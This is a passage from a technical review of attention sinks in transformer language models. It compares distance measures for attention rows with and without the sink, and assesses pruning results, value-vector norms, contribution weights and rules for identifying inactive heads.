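| Sink | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| First content token | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Second content token | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Rows p and q both divide their remaining attention 4 to 1 in favour of the first content token. Row r has the same sink share as p but divides the rest 1 to 4. The next table compares p with each of the others on three measures. Cosine similarity is higher for more similar rows, while the other two measures are lower. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two rows, and Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far two distributions lie from their average.

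| Measure | p and q, sink kept | p and r, sink kept | p and q, sink dropped | p and r, sink dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.969 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.193 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.259 | 0.085 | 0.000 | 0.849 |

With the sink, r is closer to p by all three measures. Without it, q is closer, and in fact identical to p.

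The reversal happens because the sink limits how much the content weights can differ. Rows p and r split their content attention in opposite ways, but that attention is only a tenth of the total, so their content weights differ by just 0.06. Papamichalis and Ruane proved that two rows with sink shares of at least 0.8 have a cosine similarity above 0.94 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence below 0.14, however the rest of their attention is distributed.

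### Ratios instead of differences

To avoid this compression, Papamichalis and Ruane use the Aitchison distance, named after the statistician John Aitchison, who developed methods for data that consist of shares of a whole. Greenacre and Erb (2026) explain in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data* why he worked with ratios. Laboratories with different equipment identify different sets of fatty acids, so the percentage they report for each acid depends on which others they found, but the ratio between two acids is unaffected.

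The Aitchison distance compares two rows x and y through the logarithms of their ratios, token by token. With m as the mean of these logarithms,

d(x, y)² = Σ (log(xⱼ/yⱼ) − m)²

The ratios for p and r are 1, 4 and 1/4, which give a distance of 1.96. The ratios for p and q are 1.29, 0.33 and 0.33, which give a distance of 1.10. By this distance, q is closer to p than r is, even with the sink included.

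The squared distance splits exactly into a content part and a sink part:

d(x, y)² = d(πₓ, π_y)² + (b(x) − b(y))²

The first term is the squared Aitchison distance between the two rows after dropping the sink. The second is the squared difference between their sink balances. The balance b is the logarithm of the sink's weight divided by the geometric mean of the content weights, multiplied by √((D − 1)/D) for a row of D tokens. Rows p and q have balances of 2.54 and 1.44, and this difference of 1.10 accounts for the entire distance between them. Rows p and r have the same balance, so their distance of 1.96 comes entirely from the content.

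The balance depends on how evenly the content weights are spread as well as on s. The row (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has the same sink share as p, but its balance is 2.36 instead of 2.54. Rankings by the full Aitchison distance can also reverse. If p and r both had a sink share above 0.963, r would be closer to p with the sink included, and q would be closer with it excluded. Only the content part is unaffected by this choice, because by definition it excludes the sink.

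Ratios also give very small weights a lot of influence. A drop from 0.0001 to 0.00001 changes a ratio as much as a drop from 0.5 to 0.05, but hardly affects the head's output. Papamichalis and Ruane checked how much of the squared content distance came from weights below one in a million and found at most 4.6 percent, in GPT-2. This does not show how much came from small weights above that limit.

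A weight of zero has no logarithm. Papamichalis and Ruane avoided the causal mask's zeros by using only the first 64 tokens, but the weights that Elastic-Softmax sets to zero would still be a problem.

### How often the choice matters in trained models

Papamichalis and Ruane measured how often such reversals occur in nine language models and one image model, ViT-B/16. They ran the language models on 2,000 Wikipedia passages and the image model on 2,048 photographs, and averaged each head's attention into a single row. For each model, they then drew 50,000 random triples of heads and checked which of two heads in each triple was closer to the third, once with the sink and once without. If the two answers were unrelated, they would differ in 50 percent of cases.

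The answer flipped in 17 to 47 percent of cases, depending on the model and the measure. The table shows five of the ten models. The sink shares are higher than ordinary mean scores because they come from geometric averages.

| Model | Sink share in the averaged rows | Flips, Jensen–Shannon | Flips, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.07 | 17.3% | 23.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.43 | 30.6% | 31.0% |
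| GPT-2 | 0.78 | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.69 | 43.9% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | 44.1% | 47.2% |

Flips tend to be more common in models with stronger sinks, though GPT-2 has a larger sink share than Pythia-160M but fewer flips. The result doesn't depend on using the geometric average, since arithmetic averages gave flip rates of 18 to 45 percent.

In the image model, the "sink" is a marker token in front of the image. It receives only about 4 percent of the attention, yet dropping it flipped about a fifth of the answers. In a random triple, two heads are often almost equally far from the third, so a small change can decide which is closer. The flip rate counts a flipped near-tie the same as a clear reversal like that of p, q and r.

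Dropping the sink also requires deciding which tokens belong to it. When Papamichalis and Ruane dropped the first four tokens instead of only the first, up to 18 percent of the answers changed even with the content part of the Aitchison distance, and up to 21 percent changed with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Most of the benefit seems to come from dropping the sink and less from using ratios. With the sink removed, the two measures ranked pairs of heads in nearly the same order, with correlations of about 0.96 or higher. The nearest neighbour still differed between the measures for 13 to 27 percent of heads, which matters for any method that relies on nearest neighbours.

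### Falling entropy during training

Researchers monitor attention entropy during training because very low values can accompany instability. Entropy can fall because attention is narrowing to a few relevant tokens or because the sink is growing.

Papamichalis and Ruane looked for this effect in saved checkpoints of five Pythia models. They had predicted that entropy would fall while the content division stayed roughly the same. They measured the content division by the Aitchison distance between π and an even split. The prediction failed for the three smallest models, where this distance changed by 57, 72 and 85 percent. It changed by 16 percent in the model with 1 billion parameters and by 42 percent in the one with 1.4 billion.

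They then applied the entropy identity to the same checkpoints. This analysis is exploratory, because they chose it after seeing that the prediction had failed. The table shows changes in nats from the first checkpoint to the one with the lowest entropy.

| Model | H(p) | H_b(s) | (1 − s)H(π) | Part of the fall not due to H(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | −0.78 | +0.18 | −0.96 | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | −1.55 | +0.26 | −1.81 | 53% |
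| Pythia-410M | −2.11 | +0.23 | −2.34 | 70% |
| Pythia-1B | −1.58 | +0.29 | −1.88 | 95% |
| Pythia-1.4B | −2.01 | +0.25 | −2.26 | 79% |

The term in the fourth column contains the factor 1 − s, so it shrinks whenever the sink grows and can overstate how much of the fall comes from the content tokens. In Pythia-1B, H(π) changed by only 0.07 nats while the total entropy fell by 1.58. In Pythia-70M, by contrast, most of the fall came from a narrower division of attention among content tokens.

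The percentages in the last column are 1 minus the change in H(π) divided by the change in H(p). This formula subtracts the whole change in H(π), although that change affects only the attention that goes to content. Suppose the sink share in one row grows from 0.1 to 0.5 while H(π) falls from 3.5 to 2.9. The total entropy then falls by 1.33, and the formula attributes 55 percent of the fall to the sink. The sink accounts for 77 percent if its effect is calculated before that of the content, and 59 percent if it is calculated after. The published percentages therefore probably understate the sink's contribution, though no single figure is correct because the result depends on the order of calculation.

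The failed prediction and the later analysis are compatible. In Pythia-410M, the distance from an even split changed by 85 percent while the entropy H(π) changed by only about 0.6 nats, probably because the distance is very sensitive to tiny weights that barely affect entropy. All five models belong to the same family, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds in other families.

### Removing similar heads

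The choice to keep or drop the sink also matters for pruning. When Papamichalis and Ruane removed the 20 percent of heads most similar to another head, the better choice differed between GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, as described earlier. The next table gives perplexity for three other models and adds the Aitchison distance.

| How similarity was measured | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
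| No heads removed | 15.3 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| Jensen–Shannon, sink kept | 2,094 | 311 | 33 |
| Jensen–Shannon, sink dropped | 71 | 25 | 593 |
| Aitchison, sink kept | 2,480 | 36 | 143 |
| Aitchison, sink dropped | 64 | 40 | 378 |
| Heads removed at random (two attempts) | 187 and 296 | 39 and 309 | 54 and 47 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, removing heads based on a comparison that included the sink did far more damage than removing them at random. In Pythia-1.4B, this happened when the comparison excluded the sink. Papamichalis and Ruane suggest that strong sinks compress the distances between heads into such a narrow range that the ranking carries little information. This could explain the Llama result for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but not for the full Aitchison distance, which strong sinks don't compress.

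None of these rules is reliable for pruning. Over ten models and three pruning levels, removing heads at random beat choosing them by the content part of the Aitchison distance in 15 of 30 cases. The amount of pruning matters too. With the full Aitchison distance, Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of 18 after losing 10 percent of its heads, but more than 51,000 after losing 30 percent.

A second version of the test compared heads only within the same layer and kept one head of each similar pair. The content part of the Aitchison distance then gave the best results for both Llama models and Qwen2.5, with a perplexity of 45 for Llama-3.2-1B. But it raised GPT-2's perplexity from 43.5 to 449, and the results varied widely between repeated runs. Dropping the sink wasn't enough by itself, since the Jensen–Shannon divergence without the sink gave Llama-3.2-1B a perplexity of 2,642.

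Papamichalis and Ruane tried to predict from the spread of sink shares whether keeping or dropping the sink would work better in three new models. They were right about DistilGPT2, where perplexity rose from 67 to 105 with the sink kept and to 1,161 with it dropped. They made no prediction for SmolLM2-135M, where keeping the sink also worked better. They were wrong about OPT-125M, where they expected that dropping the sink would work best and that at least one of the other rules would more than quadruple perplexity. The best rule kept the sink, and no rule did much more than double perplexity at this pruning level.

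### When to keep the sink

Keeping the sink is the right choice when measuring how much attention reaches the content. Cunningham and Cirone write the content's part of a head's output as 1 − s times an average of value vectors weighted by π, where s is the sink's share and π is the attention to the other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. Two heads with the same π but sink shares of 0.50 and 0.99 look identical once the sink is removed and the remaining attention is rescaled. But if their value vectors are similar, the content contributes about 50 times as much to the first head's output as to the second's.

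The sink also belongs in the comparison if groups of heads differ mainly in their sink share. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) grouped BERT's heads by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention weights. When Papamichalis and Ruane repeated this on 512 passages, 68 of the 144 heads gave most of their attention to the separator token. One cluster overlapped with this group by 87 to 92 percent when the sinks were kept, but the best match fell to between 46 and 49 percent when they were dropped. They call the cluster an artifact of the choice to keep the sinks, but those heads do attend mostly to the separator, and keeping the sinks makes this visible.

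Finding sinks at unknown positions also requires the full row of attention weights. Rizwan and colleagues report the row's entropy alongside their sink mass, because a head that puts nearly all its attention on one later token has near-zero entropy even though its first-token weight is low. But low entropy, like a low mixing score, can also come from sharp attention to a relevant token.

Statisticians disagree about whether comparisons of shares must give the same result after some parts are dropped. *Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement* (2023) argues that breaking this rule can be "no bad thing". Greenacre and Erb consider the rule unnecessary when the data cover every part of a meaningful whole, such as the activities that fill a 24-hour day. A full attention row is such a whole, because it covers every token the query can attend to. The case for ratios is stronger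 for the rows that Papamichalis and Ruane use, which include only the first 64 tokens.

Dropping the sink is appropriate for questions about the content tokens alone, such as whether a head follows grammatical relations. But a row with a sink share of 0.99 then counts as much as one with 0.10, although the first row's π describes only 1 percent of its query's attention. Vig and Belinkov addressed this in two ways. For entropy, they excluded queries that gave the first token more than 90 percent of their attention. To find which parts of speech a head attends to, they summed the remaining weights over all queries before dividing by the total, so each query counted in proportion to the attention it gave to content.

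## How much of a head's output comes from the first token

A common argument goes from a high first-token score to the conclusion that the head is idle:

1. The head gives most of its attention to the first token.
2. The first token's value vector is small.
3. So the head's output is small.
4. So the head does nothing for the model.

The sink ratio measures only attention to the first token. The sizes of the value vector and the output need separate measurements, and testing whether the model can do without the head requires switching it off.

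### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating what attention weights show several years before attention sinks became a research topic. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word and then combine the results in a single attention layer. They compared each word's attention weight with a gradient-based measure of how strongly the prediction depends on that word. On film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was about 0.65 in a simpler network that doesn't mix words before the attention layer. They also found that very different weights often gave nearly the same prediction. For one negative review, randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

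Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention can provide an explanation without being the only possible one. They also showed that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On one set of news articles, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling the weights on that dataset therefore proves little.

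In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter fed the recurrent network's attention weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal weights. It scored only 0.700 with weights they had trained to differ from the original while keeping the network's predictions similar. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words matter.

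*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommended avoiding the problem by using saliency methods, which are designed to measure how much each input matters to a prediction. The effect of an attention weight also depends on the vector it multiplies, so the dispute applies to transformer sinks even though it wasn't about them.

### Multiplying the weight by the vector's length

Kobayashi and colleagues added the vector to the measurement. They multiplied each attention weight by the length, or norm, of the value vector it applies to:

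norm-weighted attention = Aᵢⱼ · ‖vⱼ‖

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the value vector after the head's output matrix had converted it into the form that the head adds to the hidden state. In BERT, special tokens with higher attention weights tended to have shorter vectors. The rank correlation was −0.69 for separator tokens and −0.34 for the marker that opens the text, but only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. They took this as support for the idea that attention to the separator is a "no-op", an operation that collects nothing.

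Common words, like special tokens, tended to have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length. Attention weights showed no such relation to frequency, so BERT reduces the contribution of common words through shorter vectors rather than lower attention weights.

Norm-weighted attention still leaves out direction, so it counts two long vectors as large contributions even if they point in opposite directions and cancel.

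### How small the first token's value vector is

*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured value vectors in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. In a typical head, the first token's value vector was 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as the median, depending on the model. A large attention weight can make up for the short vector. For example, if the median length is 1 and the first token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.30, it adds a vector of length 0.27 to the head's output. The content tokens share the remaining weight of 0.1, so if their value vectors have length 1, they can add at most 0.10 together.

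Mudarisov and colleagues also identified the token with the largest product of attention weight and value vector length for each query, and classified heads by which token this usually was. It was most often the first token in about 60 percent of heads in Llama-3.2-1B and 51 percent in Gemma-7B. In the other three models, the largest group was heads where it was usually neither the first token nor the current one. The first token therefore makes the largest single contribution in many heads, despite its short value vector.

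Some sinks don't have short value vectors. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measures sinks among the image tokens in models that process both images and text. In models with full attention, these sinks took 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image, but their contribution was only 3 to 16 percent as long as the head's output. Removing this contribution barely changed the output's direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the original output).

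Gemma-4 was an exception. Its sliding-window layers can't reach the sink in the text, and the image sinks in those layers have value vectors of ordinary size. Removing the image sinks' contribution greatly changed the output's direction, with cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.67. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also separates sinks by their effect on the hidden states, which the attention weight doesn't measure, and calls only those with a large effect "computationally active".

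### From a small vector to a small output

When the first token's value vector is short, the output does have a low upper limit. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which concerns language models that generate text by diffusion, derives it from the triangle inequality. A sum of vectors can't be longer than their lengths added together:

‖oᵢ‖ ≤ Aᵢ₁‖v₁‖ + Aᵢ₂‖v₂‖ + … + Aᵢᵢ‖vᵢ‖

If the first token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.3, and the content tokens' value vectors all have length 1, the output is at most 0.37 long. A query that gives all its attention to one content token has an output of length 1. So for a single query with a high sink share, a small value vector at the first token does imply a small output.

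It is less reliable for a whole head, because a head with a high average can still produce large outputs for a few queries, as the apostrophe head does. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* handles this by classifying a head as active or dormant for each token separately, based on how much the head adds to that token's hidden state.

The limit also doesn't show how much of the output comes from the first token, or whether more attention to that token would make the output smaller, because both depend on the directions of the vectors.

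### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Cirone include direction in a measure they call the contribution weight. For query i and token j, it is

cᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ · (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) · cos(vⱼ, oᵢ)

The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the value vector relative to that of the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The value vectors are taken after the output matrix is applied, as in Kobayashi and colleagues' measure. The contribution weights in a row sum to 1, like attention weights, but a token's contribution weight is negative when that angle is greater than 90 degrees. To compare tokens across heads, Cunningham and Cirone use the combined output of all heads in the layer as oᵢ, so the weights sum to 1 over all heads and tokens together.

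In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 0.708 of the attention on average but had a contribution weight of only 0.142. The same three-decimal figures appear for the 3-billion-parameter model, which suggests a copying error in one of the two rows. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the first token received 0.632 of the attention and had a contribution weight of 0.243. Its norm-weighted attention was 0.147, so including direction raised the first token's share in that model, although Cunningham and Cirone write that including direction lowers the share in every model.

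They then tested how well each factor predicts the contribution weight in Llama-3.1-8B on web text. The table gives R², the fraction of the variation in contribution weights that each factor accounts for.

| Predictor | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative length | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Attention weight × relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
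| Attention weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

The attention weight alone is a moderately good guide to the contribution of ordinary tokens, but it is almost useless for the first token. For ordinary tokens, multiplying the weight by the cosine makes it a much better guide. Results on school mathematics problems were similar, with 0.085 for the first token and 0.455 for the others.

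The first token's contribution still depends on the attention it receives, despite the figure of 0.079. The attention weight is a factor in the formula, so without attention there is no contribution. But the weight is high in most heads, so it varies too little to account for much of the variation in the contribution. The factors also aren't independent. The output includes the first token's own contribution, so changing the attention weight also changes the relative length and the cosine.

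### Why more attention to the sink can lengthen the output

The effect of direction on the size of the output can be worked out for a single query. Let s be the sink's share, and let w be the average of the content tokens' value vectors, weighted by their rescaled attention π. The output is then o = s·v₁ + (1 − s)·w, and its length follows from

‖o‖² = s²n² + 2s(1 − s)g + (1 − s)²k²

Here n is the length of v₁, k is the length of w, and g is the inner product of v₁ and w, which is negative when the two vectors point in broadly opposite directions. Cunningham and Cirone treat k and g as constant within a head, which fits the heads of Llama-3.1-8B fairly well.

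The table below uses n = 0.3, k = 1 and g = −0.06, which corresponds to a cosine of −0.2. Cunningham and Cirone found a cosine of about −0.2 between the first token's value vector and the others, and Mudarisov and colleagues found −0.1 to −0.2 in their five models. The third column shows what the length of the output vector would be if the sink's value vector were zero.

| Sink share | Output length | Length with a zero sink vector | Sink's contribution weight |
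|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.88 | 0.267 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 |

The output is shortest when the first token's share of attention is about 0.88, and it gets longer as that share rises further. The contribution weight doesn't measure the output's length. At a share of 1, the whole output comes from the first token, but it is less than a third as long as an output made only of content.

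The minimum lies at

s = (k² − g) / (k² − 2g + n²)

Cunningham and Cirone attribute the minimum at a share below 1 to the opposed directions. Opposition is sufficient for this but not necessary. At s = 1, the slope of ‖o‖² is 2(n² − g). If g is less than n², the slope is positive, so the output gets shorter as the share drops slightly below 1, and the minimum must be below 1. Because n² is positive, any g that is negative or zero meets this condition. If v₁ and w are at right angles, the minimum length is 0.287, at a share of 0.92. Even with a cosine of +0.2, the minimum is at a share of 0.97. The output is shortest at a share of 1 only if the sink vector has length zero or its cosine with w is at least n/k, which is 0.3 in this example.

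How much this matters depends on the length of the sink's value vector. With n = 0.05, the lower end of the range that Mudarisov and colleagues found, and the same cosine of −0.2, the output's minimum length is 0.048 at a share of 0.99, which is negligibly shorter than the 0.050 at a share of 1.

Cunningham and Cirone describe k as the average length of the content vectors, but their derivation requires the length of the average vector. This is shorter because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between two content vectors is about 0.2, so if a query spreads its content attention evenly over many such vectors of length 1, their average has a length of about 0.45.

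With this k and the same sink vector, the output's length falls from 0.45 when the sink gets no attention to 0.19 when its share is 0.63, then rises to 0.30 when it gets all the attention. Moving all attention from the content to the sink therefore shortens the output by only a third. So a short value vector is weaker evidence of a small output in a head that would otherwise spread its attention widely than in one that would pick out a single token.

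### Shrinking the sink's value vector

Cunningham and Cirone also tested whether the first token's value vector matters to the model. In layers 2 to 30 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they gradually shrank the vector to zero and measured perplexity on 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank. This suggests that the model uses the vector, since removing it should have had little effect if it were only a harmless place to put attention.

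They conclude that sinks actively suppress information. Content vectors tend to share a common direction, so many small attention weights can add up to a noticeable push along it even when none of the tokens is relevant. In their account, the sink's value vector cancels this push. Mudarisov and colleagues similarly interpret the negative cosine as a learned subtraction. Barbero and colleagues favour the near-no-op reading, in which attending to the first token lets a head change the hidden state as little as possible.

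Shrinking the first token's value vector leaves that layer's attention weights unchanged, so the rise in perplexity shows that the model uses the vector itself. Attention to the first token therefore can't be a strict no-op in every head, though it could still be close to one in many heads.

But the intervention shrinks the whole vector, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the vector's direction. In the example above, the part of the sink's vector that opposes the content is 0.06 long, and the part at right angles to the content is 0.29 long. The damage could come from losing either part.

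*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) points to a third explanation. If most queries attend strongly to the sink, its value vector adds a nearly constant amount to every output. The layers above have learned to work with that constant, so removing it could harm predictions whatever its direction.

The table also shows that "suppression" needs a precise definition. In this example, the sink's value vector makes the output shorter than a zero vector would only when the sink's share is below 0.57. At a share of 0.88, it reduces the part of the output in the content direction from 0.12 to 0.07 but adds a larger part at right angles, so the output is more than twice as long as with a zero vector. At high shares, the output is small mainly because the content receives little attention, which is also how a near no-op works.

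Cunningham and Cirone's other evidence for suppression is that, in one head, short outputs lay outside a cone that contains 90 percent of the content vectors but moved inside it when the sink's vector was set to zero. Geometry almost guarantees this move, because the output without the sink is a weighted average of content vectors. The move doesn't show that the remaining output is harmful noise.

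A more direct test would remove only the part of the sink's vector that opposes the content. If perplexity rose as much as before, opposition would be the likely cause. Another test would replace the sink's contribution in each head with its average over many queries. If perplexity stayed low, a constant would be enough to explain the vector's role.

### Which heads depend on the vector

In each head, the first token's own output is its value vector. Shrinking that vector in every layer can therefore change the token's hidden states and keys in later layers, which can change how much attention it receives there. An experiment can avoid this by keeping the original vector when the first token is the query.

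Fu, Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the first token's value vectors to zero in the cache after the model had computed them. They did this either in all heads or only in heads with a first-token score above 0.75. The table shows the average over nine benchmarks and, separately, the result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Heads with a zero first-token vector | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Qwen3-14B, average | Qwen3-14B, MMLU |
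|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 75.4 | 66.9 | 79.1 |
| All | 64.1 | 50.3 | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| Only those scoring above 0.75 | 70.4 | 75.5 | 67.1 | 79.1 |

Zeroing all heads lowered the smaller model's MMLU score by a third, though Fu, Zeng and colleagues call the loss from zeroing negligible. The loss varied greatly by task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 87.6 before and after zeroing.

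The last row supports the near-no-op reading for heads with very strong sinks, where the model seems not to need the first token's value vector. How widely this applies depends on how many heads score above 0.75. The damage in the second row must come largely from heads with lower scores, or from the combined effect of changing both groups. Some of these lower-scoring heads may still count as sink heads at the usual threshold of 0.3, so a sink-head share can include heads whose first-token value vector the model needs.

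A low contribution weight doesn't prove that the vector is dispensable either. Cunningham and Cirone compared measures of token importance by zeroing the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens and recording the rise in perplexity. Contribution weights identified the important content tokens better than attention weights did, but the main comparison excluded sinks. When sinks could be removed too, ranking by attention made the model collapse immediately, because it put the sinks first. By this test, a token is important if removing it does damage, so attention ranked the sinks correctly and contribution weights ranked them too low. Cunningham and Cirone instead treat the result as a failure of attention weights, because sinks carry no meaning.

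If removing the sink's value vector damages a trained model, that doesn't show that the model had to learn to use it. Gu and colleagues trained small models with an extra key whose value vector was fixed at zero, and these models predicted text as well as ordinary ones. Their main sink couldn't oppose the content or add a constant, so a model of that size can learn to do without either. A larger model that has learned to use its sink's value vector may still depend on it.

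## Whether a high score marks a head the model can do without

The direct way to test whether a model needs a head is to set its output to zero and measure how much worse the model performs. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) did this by multiplying each head's output by a mask of 1 or 0, first removing one head at a time and then all but one head in a layer. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), most of BERT's 144 heads contribute very little. If a model can lose almost any single head, then showing that it can lose one with a high first-token score proves little. The score is useful only if high-scoring heads are removable more often than heads chosen at random.

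### A head that is idle on prose and active on code

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* tested head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, counting from zero. This head attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text but to many different tokens on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero hardly changed the model's prediction loss on Wikipedia but raised it considerably on GitHub. The head's first-token score is therefore high on the text where the model can do without it and lower on the text where it is needed.

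This is good evidence that such heads exist, but not that a high score usually means inactivity. The researchers chose this head because the condition that activates it is easy to interpret.

In other cases, a head can need a high score to do its job. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* proves this for the trigger task described earlier. Any single-layer softmax model whose error approaches zero must give nearly all its attention to a fixed sink token at every position without a trigger. Zeroing the head would destroy the response to the trigger despite the head's high score.

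### Twelve rules for finding inactive heads

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared the first-token score with other signs of inactivity. They used six measures:

| Measure for each head | Sign of inactivity |
|---|---|
| First-token score | High |
| Average entropy of the attention rows | Low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Low |
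| Average length of all value vectors | Low |
| Length of the head output at the last token | Low |
| Average length of the head output over all tokens | Low |

Each measure gives two rules, one using its raw value and one using that value divided by the average for all heads in the same layer, for 12 rules in total. The division matters because the typical length of a value vector varies with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1 can be the longest in the first layer but the shortest in the last.

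They applied the rules to 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families while the models answered MMLU questions. For each input, they scored every head and zeroed those beyond a threshold, so the set of removed heads changed from question to question. They varied the threshold to remove up to about 30 percent of heads and recorded the largest percentage they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original. The table shows five of the models.

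| Model | Removable by first-token score | Removable by the best other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01% | 10.97% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also ranked the rules by accuracy over the whole range of thresholds. Average output length relative to the layer came first in eight of the 14 models and among the top three in 13. The first-token score came first in only two, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-14B.

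The average of 12.18 percent somewhat overstates how well the other rules perform, because it uses the best of 11 for each model, chosen on the same benchmark. A fairer comparison would use one rule for every model. Relative output length gave the best result in eight models and removed 7.29 percent of heads in Qwen2.5-3B. Even if it had removed no heads in the other five, its average would be 8.8 percent, nearly twice that of the first-token score.

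Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude from the difference between the two averages that the first-token score misses more than 7 percent of heads that are inactive. This is a minimum, because the figure would be exact only if the larger set included every head identified by the first-token score, and the two sets overlap very little.

On two other multiple-choice benchmarks, the gap was similar or larger. The averages were 10.01 and 21.38 percent on PIQA, which tests physical common sense, and 6.90 and 14.45 percent on WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to. Results for individual models were erratic. By the first-token score on PIQA, no heads were removable in Llama-3.1-8B but 31.30 percent were in its Instruct version, although fine-tuning hardly changed the distribution of scores. Because the 1 percent limit is a sharp cut-off, a small dip in accuracy can greatly change a model's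 result.

### Why the rules select different heads

To measure the overlap, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each rule to select about 10 percent of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. For each rule based on entropy, value vectors or outputs, fewer than 19 percent of the selected heads were also among those with the highest first-token scores. Two random selections of this size would share about 10 percent of their heads.

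Four invented heads show how this can happen. The content tokens' value vectors have length 1 except in the last row, where all value vectors have length 0.1. The last column gives the triangle inequality's upper bound on the output's length.

| Attention pattern | Weight on the first token | Longest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
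| 0.48 each on the first token and a full stop, with value vectors of length 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 on the second token, whose value vector has length 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Spread over many tokens with short value vectors | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The first-token score ranks the first head as the most inactive, although its output may be the longest of the four. Measuring output length identifies the other three heads as inactive. Dividing that length by the layer average can change the order again, because a length of 0.34 is small in a layer where the average is 4 but ordinary in a layer where the average is 0.4.

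Similar patterns occur in trained models. Among heads with short outputs, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found some with a sink on the first token, some with a sink on the second and some with two sinks. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as its sink, and the OLMo-2 models often use an additional later token. This helps explain why the first-token score works badly for these models. It works much better for Qwen2.5-14B, where the sink is on the first token.

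A threshold for the first-token score is also harder to transfer between datasets than one for relative output length. Selecting 15 percent of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct required a first-token threshold of 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande and 0.265 on PIQA. For relative output length, the thresholds were 0.457, 0.473 and 0.435. Sequence length probably explains part of the variation in the first-token threshold. First-token scores fall as inputs get longer, and the MMLU prompts include five worked examples and run to about 3,000 tokens, whereas the PIQA prompts include no examples.

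Fu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of head activity, which relies on a single sink, can miss other tokens that absorb attention. They suggest looking for any token that combines a high attention weight with a short value vector. That search would catch the second and third heads in the table, but not the fourth, which has no sink.

### Removing the heads with the highest scores

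Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, found more support for using the first-token score to identify heads a model can do without. They measured every head's score on MMLU prompts in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, then removed one head at a time. Removing a high-scoring head barely changed MMLU accuracy in any of the models, while removing a low-scoring head had more variable effects and sometimes lowered accuracy noticeably.

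The pattern was clearest in the deeper layers, where scores were high and the average loss from removing a head was close to zero. Early layers were less consistent. In Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, the early heads had low scores, but removing them had little effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, some early layers had high scores, and removing their heads sometimes reduced accuracy.

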